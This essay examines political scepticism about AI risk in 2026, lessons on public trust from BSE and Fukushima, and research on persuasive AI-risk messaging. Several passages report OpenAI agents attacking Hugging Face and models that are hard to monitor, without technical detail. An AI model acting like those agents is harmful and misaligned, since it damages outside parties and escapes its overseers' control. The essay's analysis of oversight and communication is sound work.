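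In 2018 Baum asked whether doubt about superintelligence could become a political tool. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims to improve understanding, from politicised scepticism, which people express in public for another purpose, such as avoiding regulation. A statement can have both motives, and a lobbyist can use an argument that a scholar made in good faith.

Baum saw only hints of this at the time. Some academics seemed keen to protect their field's reputation, because inflated promises about AI had led to funding cuts before. Mark Zuckerberg and a few other technology executives had played down the danger. But nobody was paying for advertising campaigns, and most sceptics did not attack those who were worried. One sceptic apologised for quoting a comparison of Nick Bostrom to Trump.

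Baum still thought that politicised doubt about superintelligence could be even more effective than the tobacco industry's campaign:

- Many of the people who understand AI best are building it, and so have a reason to avoid restrictions.
- Plenty of AI researchers were already sceptical for their own reasons, so a campaign would not have to pay for its experts.
- Nobody can test a machine that doesn't exist, and forecasts about it have no simple physics behind them.
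- Some AI companies also run the social networks and search engines where people get their news.

He did not assume that such a campaign would do harm, since the sceptics might be right or the proposed regulation might be bad. He also noted that companies could instead express concern to look responsible and avoid regulation.

### Trump calls AI risk a hoax

Baum's argument was tested in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk* (2026), Coxon wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, citing AI's growing ability to build its own successors and a July cyberattack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar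 swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported a slower pace the next day. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, called for urgent action.

President Trump responded on 14 September with a series of social media posts dismissing "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" as a hoax, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He suggested that the people calling for guardrails had also warned about climate change, which he called a hoax too. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump grouped AI fears with the Russia investigation and his own impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic.

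The same day, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, while Huang was being interviewed on stage in Los Angeles. Trump assured the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over". Huang, whose company sells the chips that most advanced AI runs on, has also described the risks as overblown.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had already blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that he said included former Biden officials. As the September warnings spread, he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the warnings were a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) connected with the election season and competition from open-source AI.

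Calling something a hoax goes further than doubting it, because it implies that somebody knows the story is false. The evidence for that is poor. Coxon quit his job, and in the AI Impacts survey even researchers who had barely thought about the subject typically did not rule out extinction. Trump's comparison with climate change is also misleading, since scientists have measured global warming with thermometers, while nobody has observed an AI takeover. A person can reasonably doubt the takeover forecast without thinking Coxon or Amodei made it up.

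Trump's own statements were inconsistent. On 13 September he told reporters that he wouldn't downplay concerns about AI. Hagstrom (2026), in *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*, quotes his view that the technology would bring "more good than bad", a mild and common opinion. Even in the posts about the hoax, he took credit for having stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which makes sense only if AI can do harm. He probably accepts some hazards and minimises them, since his phrase "all other things bad", read literally, would deny well-documented fraud and cyberattacks.

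Baum had raised the possibility that doubt about AI risk would become political, and by September 2026 it had. In 2018 he found that most sceptics did not attack the people who gave warnings, but now Trump and Sacks did. He had paid most attention to AI companies as a possible source of politicised doubt. In September, however, a president, an adviser and a chip supplier led the attack, and the heads of leading AI companies gave the warnings. Control of social media also did not work quite as he had suggested it might. Elon Musk, who owns both an AI company and the social network X, supported Amodei's call to slow down.

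### The administration's reasons

The administration's main argument is competition with China. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, on the government's AI website, describes a race for "global dominance" in which the country with the largest AI industry will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", and he argues that a slowdown would throw away America's lead.

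This is a serious concern if the leading country would gain a lasting advantage. But Trump also says that America is ahead "by a lot", and a country with a large lead can take some time for testing and stay ahead. Altman answered that competitive pressure did not justify recklessness and that the companies needed the government's help with international coordination. That help would be necessary, because American companies can't make Chinese ones slow down.

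The administration also suspects that AI companies want regulation for their own benefit. Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that there were "obviously risks", but said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" that so many AI companies were begging for regulation. In November, after Amodei had outlined legislation for the most advanced developers, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry controls the rules that are supposed to control it. The worry is sensible, because a large company can pay for audits and lawyers that would ruin a start-up. Industries have also influenced their own rules before, as when Japan's nuclear industry helped write the tsunami standard that its regulator adopted.

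Trump's version of the suspicion contradicts Vance's. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would bankrupt the companies, they are not asking for them out of greed. Another explanation is that the executives think the danger is real and want rules that bind their competitors too. This fits Altman's request for a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but not OpenAI's opposition to California's bill two years earlier.

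Basu attributes Trump's enthusiasm to how well the AI boom suits him. It offers a race America is winning, huge construction projects, a rising stock market and technology executives competing for his attention. The warnings come from experts telling him no. This resembles solution aversion, since a slowdown would threaten several things he values, but experiments on groups of voters can't establish why one man believes what he does.

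### The policy that followed

Before September the administration had been moving towards more oversight. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes a 2 June order that asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release.

On 29 September Trump met technology executives at the White House, including Amodei, Musk, Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Vance praised the administration's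 preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

The voluntary audit agreement makes it hard to describe the administration's policy as plain denial, because there would be no point in auditing companies if there were no risks to find. It also gave the companies something they had asked for, since Altman had said he was excited by the idea of independent auditors. But because the agreement is voluntary, a company can withdraw when the audits become inconvenient. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding regulation.

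Trump also signed an order that day to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, writes that the order covers official documents and communications. The change may confuse the argument about risk, because many sceptics doubt that anyone will build a superintelligence soon, and American officials now use almost the same word for existing software.

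### China's official language

Trump claimed that China was the only one happy about the "conspiracy" against AI. But in November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published its own warning. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* argued that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). Earlier that month, China's economic planning agency had promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

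An essay in a party journal does not commit China to a policy, and Chinese companies have kept releasing powerful models. China also has a motive to encourage caution in a rival that is ahead. But the journal is written mainly for Chinese officials, so the essay is unlikely to be an attempt to mislead Americans.

Solution aversion is one possible explanation for the contrast with Washington. The remedy for runaway AI is usually more state control over companies, which the Chinese government favours anyway. By the same reasoning, Chinese officials could accept the warning too easily, because it justifies powers they already want.

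### Whether Americans have split by party

So far the public shows no clear sign of dividing over AI as it did over climate change. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) found that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The poll was published on 8 October, more than three weeks after Trump's posts.

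In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026). That total would be hard to reach without many Republicans. For example, if Republicans make up 30% of adults and 85% of everyone else is concerned, about 45% of Republicans must be concerned.

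These polls don't rule out an emerging partisan split. A view can have majority support in both parties and still be much more common in one, and someone worried about jobs or data centres can think AI is developing too fast while agreeing with Trump that a takeover is a hoax. The clearest sign of a split would be a fall in Republican concern after 14 September while Democratic concern held steady or rose. To detect that, pollsters would have to ask the same question before and after that date and compare the parties.

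It is also hard to predict how quickly the parties would split over AI. Republican doubt about climate science grew over decades, but Republicans became considerably less worried about COVID-19 between April and June 2020. Democratic leaders could cause a split, as Trump's posts could. If leaders such as Jeffries make slowing AI a party goal, Merkley and Stecula's findings suggest that some Republicans will turn against it for that reason alone. In September the two parties in Congress had not yet taken opposite sides, and lawmakers from both had demanded information from OpenAI and opened investigations.

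## What happens to public trust when a hazard is played down

People can judge a warning or a reassurance by the record of the authority that gives it. An authority that plays down a hazard may keep people calm for years, but if the hazard proves real, they have good reason to doubt the authority's next statement, even if it is correct.

### Whether trust falls faster than it rises

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) that trust in those who manage risks is much easier to destroy than to create. He asked 103 students to imagine a nuclear power plant in their community and to rate how strongly each of 45 news items would affect their trust in it. Bad news, such as managers covering up a problem, had far more effect than good news, such as a government inspector working on site. The only good news that had much effect was a board of local citizens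 and environmentalists with legal authority to close the plant.

Slovic thought trust was easier to lose than to gain for several reasons. An accident is a definite event that makes the news, while a year of safe operation is hard to notice. People also find bad news more believable than good news, and once they distrust an authority they avoid the contact that might change their minds.

The students were predicting their own reactions, though, and the comparison was uneven because drunk employees are shocking, while most people already expect a nuclear plant to hire carefully. Later researchers found that existing attitudes matter too. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys in which people's reactions to news depended on both their initial trust in the nuclear or food industry and whether the news was good or bad. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon surveyed 396 people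 in Britain about genetically modified food in 2004. Bad news again had more effect than good, but most respondents already disliked the technology, so part of the difference came from people accepting news that fitted their views.

An authority that people trust can probably withstand some bad news. If it loses that trust, it becomes more vulnerable to bad news and gets little credit for good news.

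### Mad cow disease in Britain

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that British vets identified in cattle in 1986. The official inquiry described it as "a known hazard to cattle and an unknown hazard to humans" (Farrar and Davis, 2000, *Following that Whitehall herd instinct*).

The argument for staying calm about BSE was respectable. The disease looked like scrapie, which affects sheep, and people had eaten sheep with scrapie for more than two centuries without apparent harm. In 1989 scientific advisers called the risk to humans remote, but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if they were wrong. The government banned brains, spinal cords and some other cattle organs from human food later that year.

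In May 1990 vets found a disease similar to BSE in a domestic cat. Scrapie had never been known to infect cats. The government's chief medical officer responded that British beef was safe for everyone to eat. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. Ministers and officials repeated the reassurance for almost six years. Then, on 20 March 1996, the health secretary told Parliament that ten young people had developed a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a fatal brain disease, and that BSE was the most likely cause. The new variant has killed 178 people in Britain.

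The BSE Inquiry (2000), led by the judge Lord Phillips, found that the British government had not lied about the disease. Ministers believed the risk to humans was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. The inquiry still concluded that "this campaign of reassurance was a mistake". When the government announced in 1996 that BSE had probably been transmitted to humans, the public felt betrayed and lost confidence in official statements about risk.

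According to Phillips's BSE Inquiry, the government published the evidence that BSE might not behave like scrapie but never told the public that the perceived likelihood of a danger to humans had changed. The Inquiry also criticised some official statements for calling beef safe without mentioning that this depended on slaughterhouses removing the banned organs properly. People took these statements to mean that BSE could not infect humans at all.

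The reassurance may also have made beef more dangerous. The government did not explain the possible risk to humans even to those who had to carry out and enforce the precautions. A slaughterhouse worker who believes a rule is only for show has less reason to remove every piece of spinal cord, and the inquiry found serious failures in enforcement.

Opposition politicians judged the government more harshly. In a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 2001), one speaker said ministers had not trusted the public to understand uncertainty, and had known since February 1988 that civil servants were worried about human health. The speaker quoted Phillips's description of the aim of the government's messages as "sedation".

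The eventual death toll was about one person in 300,000, so the risk to any individual from eating beef really was small. Ministers could have truthfully said so, while also explaining what they didn't know and why the organ ban mattered, but they promised that beef was safe and lost trust as a result.

It is less certain how much trust ministers lost, because the inquiry relied more on documents and witnesses than on polls. The polling company MORI found that only 11% of Britons trusted government ministers to tell the truth in 1993, and 12% in 1997. Ministers had little general trust to lose, so the damage was probably to confidence in official advice about food.

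One remedy was to separate advice about food from the ministry that promoted farming. Britain's Food Standards Agency opened in 2000, and Just Food reported that its chairman, John Krebs, promised it would never withhold vital information about food risks. In the agency's surveys since 2020, roughly seven in ten or more of the people who know something about it have said they trust it to do its job. There is no comparable figure for the old ministry, but this suggests that a new body can earn trust after an old one has lost it.

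### Trust in Japan before and after 2011

Japan's authorities had gone further than Britain's by promoting the safety myth. The public relations firm Edelman surveys trust every year among well-educated people who follow the news. Between its 2011 and 2012 reports, trust in energy companies in Japan fell from 75% to 29%, and trust in the government from 51% to 25%.

These figures also reflect how people judged the government's handling of an earthquake and tsunami that killed nearly 20,000 people. Poortinga, Aoyagi and Pidgeon (2013) looked specifically at nuclear power, comparing surveys from Japan and Britain before and after the accident. They concluded that the Japanese public had completely lost trust in nuclear safety and regulation, while attitudes in Britain hardly changed. Broken promises can't explain the whole difference, because Japanese people had also lived through the accident.

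The timing suggests that what people learned afterwards mattered too. The Pew Research Center found that 44% of Japanese wanted less reliance on nuclear power in spring 2011, just after the accident, and 70% did a year later. By then the public had heard much more about what TEPCO and its regulators had known, but they had also heard about contaminated food and a long evacuation.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

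Officials who leave out uncertainty often fear that people will stop listening if they mention it. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 participants. People read short texts containing a figure on a subject such as unemployment, migration or global warming. Some texts gave only the figure, while others added a numerical range or a sentence saying that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower. Participants then rated how certain the figure seemed and how much they trusted it and its source.

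Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust fell only slightly, and mostly when the text expressed the uncertainty in words. One of the experiments ran on the BBC News website, so not all the participants were paid volunteers reading invented texts. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* concludes that giving the uncertainty as a number makes people less confident in the figure, as it should, without making them distrust whoever supplied it.

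A vague sentence may be worse for trust because readers can't tell how bad the problem is. "Somewhat higher or lower" could mean 2% or 50%, and it can sound like an excuse.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) repeated the test using COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people in several countries. Giving a numerical range slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in the source. This is reassuring because the pandemic was frightening and politically divisive, which unemployment figures usually aren't.

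These experiments measured trust straight after reading, before anyone could learn that the figure was wrong. The BSE case depends on what happens after people find out. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 328 British adults, who read an invented government announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine. One version presented the vaccine's effectiveness as certain and the other as uncertain. After participants read information that contradicted the announcement, trust in the government fell more among those who had read the confident version. The study was small and online, but it supports the inquiry's view that overconfident reassurance is risky.

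In 2020, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed research on communicating scientific uncertainty and found that error ranges usually did no harm, but news that experts disagreed often did. This is a problem for communicating AI risk, where most of the uncertainty comes from expert disagreement. A range of 1% to 50% for the chance of catastrophe reflects that disagreement, so presenting it as a measurement with an error bar would be misleading.

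### Whether repeated warnings wear out belief

Carnation, a small town in Washington state, has a siren to warn residents if the dam upstream fails, and it has gone off by mistake several times. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that the mayor drives to the evacuation site each time and finds nobody else is coming. One resident said she would wait next time to find out whether the alarm was real.

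LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, studied this effect with a game in which participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated brought a large penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. The researchers varied how often a computer advised participants to salt on nights that stayed above freezing.

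Participants made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was very high or very low. A system can avoid nearly all false alarms only by issuing no warning on nights when frost is quite possible. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference, but adding the probability of frost improved both people's decisions and their willingness to follow the advice. This makes sense because someone who has heard "30% chance of frost" has no reason to feel cheated by a mild night. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) reports that there were 354 participants and describes the cry-wolf effect as moderate.

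Results from real disasters are mixed:

- The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the recent false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed between 12% and 29% more people.
- Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false tornado alarms were less likely to protect themselves. Oddly, residents' own impressions of how often the warnings were wrong did not match the real rate.
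- Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter questioned coastal residents after two hurricanes in 1996. The first had led to an evacuation that proved unnecessary for many of them, but this had little influence on whether they left for the second.

The two tornado studies compare places that may differ in other ways, such as housing. False alarms probably do make people less likely to respond to warnings, and the size of the effect depends on how often false alarms happen and how much loss or disruption each one causes.

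This research applies poorly to warnings of an AI catastrophe. Players of the salting game saw a result every morning, so they could learn how reliable the advice was. Nobody can learn that way about human extinction, which can happen only once. A decade without disaster would not refute a warning that the risk was 10%, because that leaves a 90% chance that nothing happens. A correct warning can also look like a false alarm if safety measures prevent the harm.

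People will still judge those who warn about AI by their record, and they can check smaller claims or claims with dates. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The delay had few drawbacks and was reasonable given how little anyone knew, but sceptics have cited it ever since. Someone who says that a disaster *will* happen by a certain year risks much more public trust than someone who gives a probability and says what would change it.

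### Trust in AI companies and governments

AI companies and their regulators start with much less trust than Japan's energy companies had before Fukushima. In a Pew report from April 2025, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. AI experts were almost as doubtful, at 55% for companies and 53% for the government.

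Trust varies widely in other countries. Another Pew survey that year, covering 25 countries, found that a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* put Americans' trust in their own government to regulate AI at 31%, the lowest of any country in its comparison. Pew's figure for Americans was 44%, but the questions differed, so the gap doesn't show a decline.

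Gallup and Bentley University found that the share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. All these surveys took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so they can't measure its effect on trust.

People who don't believe a company's promise that its model is safe may not believe its warnings either, so they depend more on information from outsiders.

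### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a detailed report in late August. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to what employees have.

About three weeks later, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

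OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company also told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

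The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in social media posts and in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had done wrong |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed |
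| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes |

The three also denied leaking a story about how hard OpenAI's Astra models are to monitor. Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext and said the company had put its near-term interests ahead of safety.

Constantin (2026) later wrote in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. An employer could suspect that the researchers were hiding something, but many people who work in security routinely use disappearing messages, and the setting doesn't reveal what anyone wrote.

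Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, and it may have good evidence for the dismissals that would expose those secrets if published. The researchers have their own reasons to describe the dismissals as retaliation. OpenAI holds nearly all the evidence that could settle the matter and has not disclosed specific reasons for the dismissals. METR declined to comment.

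The dismissals could still reduce what the public learns about AI hazards, even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. Korbak and colleagues say their former colleagues no longer know what is allowed and are afraid to speak. An employee who is unsure which conversations with an auditor are allowed will probably say less, which will make the auditor's next report worse. OpenAI says it agrees with the researchers' recommendations, which include keeping outside auditors inside the company and setting clear rules for how staff may work with them. Publishing those rules would be an easy way to limit the damage.

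Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October and asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Constantin reports that the Democrats, citing *The New York Times*, said two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, OpenAI, like TEPCO, had an internal warning before the accident, and the public heard about it only afterwards.

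On the day of the letter, OpenAI said it had replayed the attack with new monitoring software, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. That would be an improvement, but a monitor designed after an attack should do well on that attack. An independent evaluator would want to know how it performs on attacks its designers haven't seen and how often it raises false alarms.

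## Which messages about AI risk change opinions

People who distrust AI companies may still listen to a warning if it comes from someone else or is worded differently. Researchers and campaign groups have tested many messages about AI since 2022. Their results seem to conflict, partly because some tests measured whether people believed in a danger, some whether they supported a policy, and others whether they would act.

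A message can succeed on one of these measures and fail on another. Noah Wilson, who ran a pilot study of a three-minute article on superintelligence, points to a survey in which 67% of respondents thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than humans, but 72% worried little or not at all about AI risks.

### Dangers that make people want to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an American test that the Seismic Foundation, which wants more public pressure for AI regulation, carried out with two other organisations in October 2025. The test compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each of the 1,063 participants answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and participants picked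 the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly.

Of the six themes, jobs came first and children second. Existential risk came last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons did modestly well, mostly among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message can make a whole theme look weak. For example, a message about an AI therapist that made the speaker "doubt what's even real" lowered the average for mental health. Without it, the average was zero, because people chose the other two messages as best and worst about equally often.

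Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. Their test can't establish that, because it compared six themes with each other and had no comparison group that saw no messages. One theme would have come last even if all six had made people more willing to act. The study also measured which messages people preferred, not whether anyone then signed a petition or wrote to a politician. The result for jobs needs caution too, because people in focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

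Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail:

- people push away reminders of their own death
- they underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario of rapidly accelerating AI feels unrealistic
- they engage more easily with dangers they can relate to their own lives

A simpler explanation is that many participants thought extinction was unlikely. The test didn't measure how likely they considered it, so it can't distinguish people who avoid a frightening thought from those who have considered the claim and don't believe it.

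The paper also discusses a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that raised public concern. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people in 1983 knew about Hiroshima, and millions of them remembered the Second World War. This explains why nuclear war felt less abstract than an AI takeover, but not why reminders of death didn't put viewers off.

A British trial from March 2026 also put extinction last. Social Change Lab, a research organisation that studies protest movements, had 3,467 adults read about harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. The trial was randomised, and the researchers had registered their plan in advance. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, gives these scores:

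| Harm | Willingness-to-act score |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Jobs | 58 |
| Relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The essay does not explain how Social Change Lab calculated the scores. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the scores are relative to the highest-scoring harm. If so, a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people were willing to act, and the scores can't show whether reading about extinction had a small effect or none.

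More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. Signatures are better evidence of action than stated preferences, but the essay gives only the overall figure, which doesn't show whether messages about the environment produced more signatures than messages about extinction. Social Change Lab had planned eight groups in its funding proposal on Manifund, a website for funding projects, and listed signing a petition and joining a campaign as possible outcomes. It also acknowledged that messages that work in an experiment may not work outside it.

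Jobs came first in the American results, but this does not contradict the British order, because environmental damage was not among the six American themes. Extinction came last in both countries, with different participants and methods, so it is probably a poor choice for a short message meant to get the public to act.

The AI risk that worries people most may not be the one they are most willing to act on. According to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, Social Change Lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) infers from this research that AI-enabled warfare is also the most likely cause of protest. But environmental damage scored highest for willingness to act. Someone who is terrified of autonomous weapons may have no idea what to do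 about them, but can attend a planning meeting about a proposed data centre.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. This may mean that making people angry leads them to act, but people who already disliked AI companies could have been both angrier and more willing to sign.

The essay also cites the size of protests as support. PauseAI, which campaigns against extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest march, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania collected over 1,800 signatures. This is a poor comparison, because signing a petition takes much less effort than joining a march. The march also didn't test the extinction message alone, because PauseAI UK organised it with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with existing harms, and says the two groups were represented in equal numbers.

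It is also not clear that public concern about loss of control has fallen. The essay cites Seismic's survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries as evidence that it fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, cite the same survey among polls in which concern has held steady at around 60%. The September 2026 Quinnipiac poll of Americans also found widespread concern about human survival.

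### An hour spent on the extinction argument

People who give the argument more time may respond differently. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard. He then discussed objections for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, before taking questions from the audience. Kestin asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing.

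About 180 people attended a public event, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their median answer for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment moved from the 40–60% bracket to the 60–80% bracket. This overstates the change, because the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9% and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and more people agreed strongly.

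The effect depended on how much people said they already knew about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' opinions changed most, which makes sense because the others had probably heard the arguments before. The fall among self-described experts comes from only two people and could easily be chance. Confidence also rose most among people with little prior familiarity, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares interpret the general rise in confidence as a sign of greater clarity, but it could also mean that one evening with a single invited speaker left newcomers more confident than the evidence justified.

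The survey has serious limits, most of which Kestin and Soares acknowledge. Respondents had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and their typical estimate beforehand was already far above that of AI researchers. They also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers. The survey had no comparison group, such as people who attended a talk on something else and answered the same questions twice. Some respondents may have given higher figures because they could tell what the speaker hoped for, even though their answers were anonymous. Nobody checked whether the change lasted. The speaker was also one of the two people who analysed the survey, which measured the speaker's own persuasiveness.

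Still, the Harvard result counts against the view that most people can't engage with the idea of extinction. So do Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which headlines about extinction made ordinary participants think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Both studies measured belief, not whether anyone went on to join a campaign or write to a politician.

### Who gives the warning

Yampolskiy's 2021 survey of AI risk scepticism quoted early advice that people discussing the danger should name credible people who share the concern and avoid science fiction and vivid pictures of disaster. More recent tests give some reason to doubt each part of this advice.

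*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these "dial tests", participants turn a dial as they listen, so researchers can see which sentences they like. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run the companies building AI, had said so. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

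Before the August round, more details emerged about the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the attack. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm said the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that participants stopped seeing the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

This is useful, but weak evidence about how much the change helped. The summary gives no scores or number of participants. Engagious also made other changes between the rounds. For example, it dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't think was true of themselves, and said that AI is dehumanising. It also acknowledged that the danger sounded like something from Hollywood. Any of these changes could have helped, and a different group might have been easier to persuade.

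The three executives may have failed because conservatives suspected them of self-interest, so their failure doesn't show that credible messengers are useless. A fairer test of the early advice would use people with less to gain, such as a retired general or a scientist who doesn't work for an AI company. An article in Waging Nonviolence (2025) argues that the movement needs credible, passionate people who can describe AI threats "in human terms". It notes that even Geoffrey Hinton's warning about the end of humanity soon dropped out of the news.

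The advice against science fiction looks too strict. After hearing about Hugging Face, participants in the August groups mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious thinks the films may have given them a familiar reference point. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such films make an AI takeover seem like something for superhero villains. Both could be right, because a film reference may help someone understand an event that has happened but make a prediction sound more fanciful.

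Vivid stories can also work. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, the most compelling narrative was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was the only hypothetical story in the comparison (the rest came from news reports), and people can find a story compelling without thinking its events are likely. The emotional story about the AI therapist did badly in the American message test, so vividness alone evidently isn't enough.

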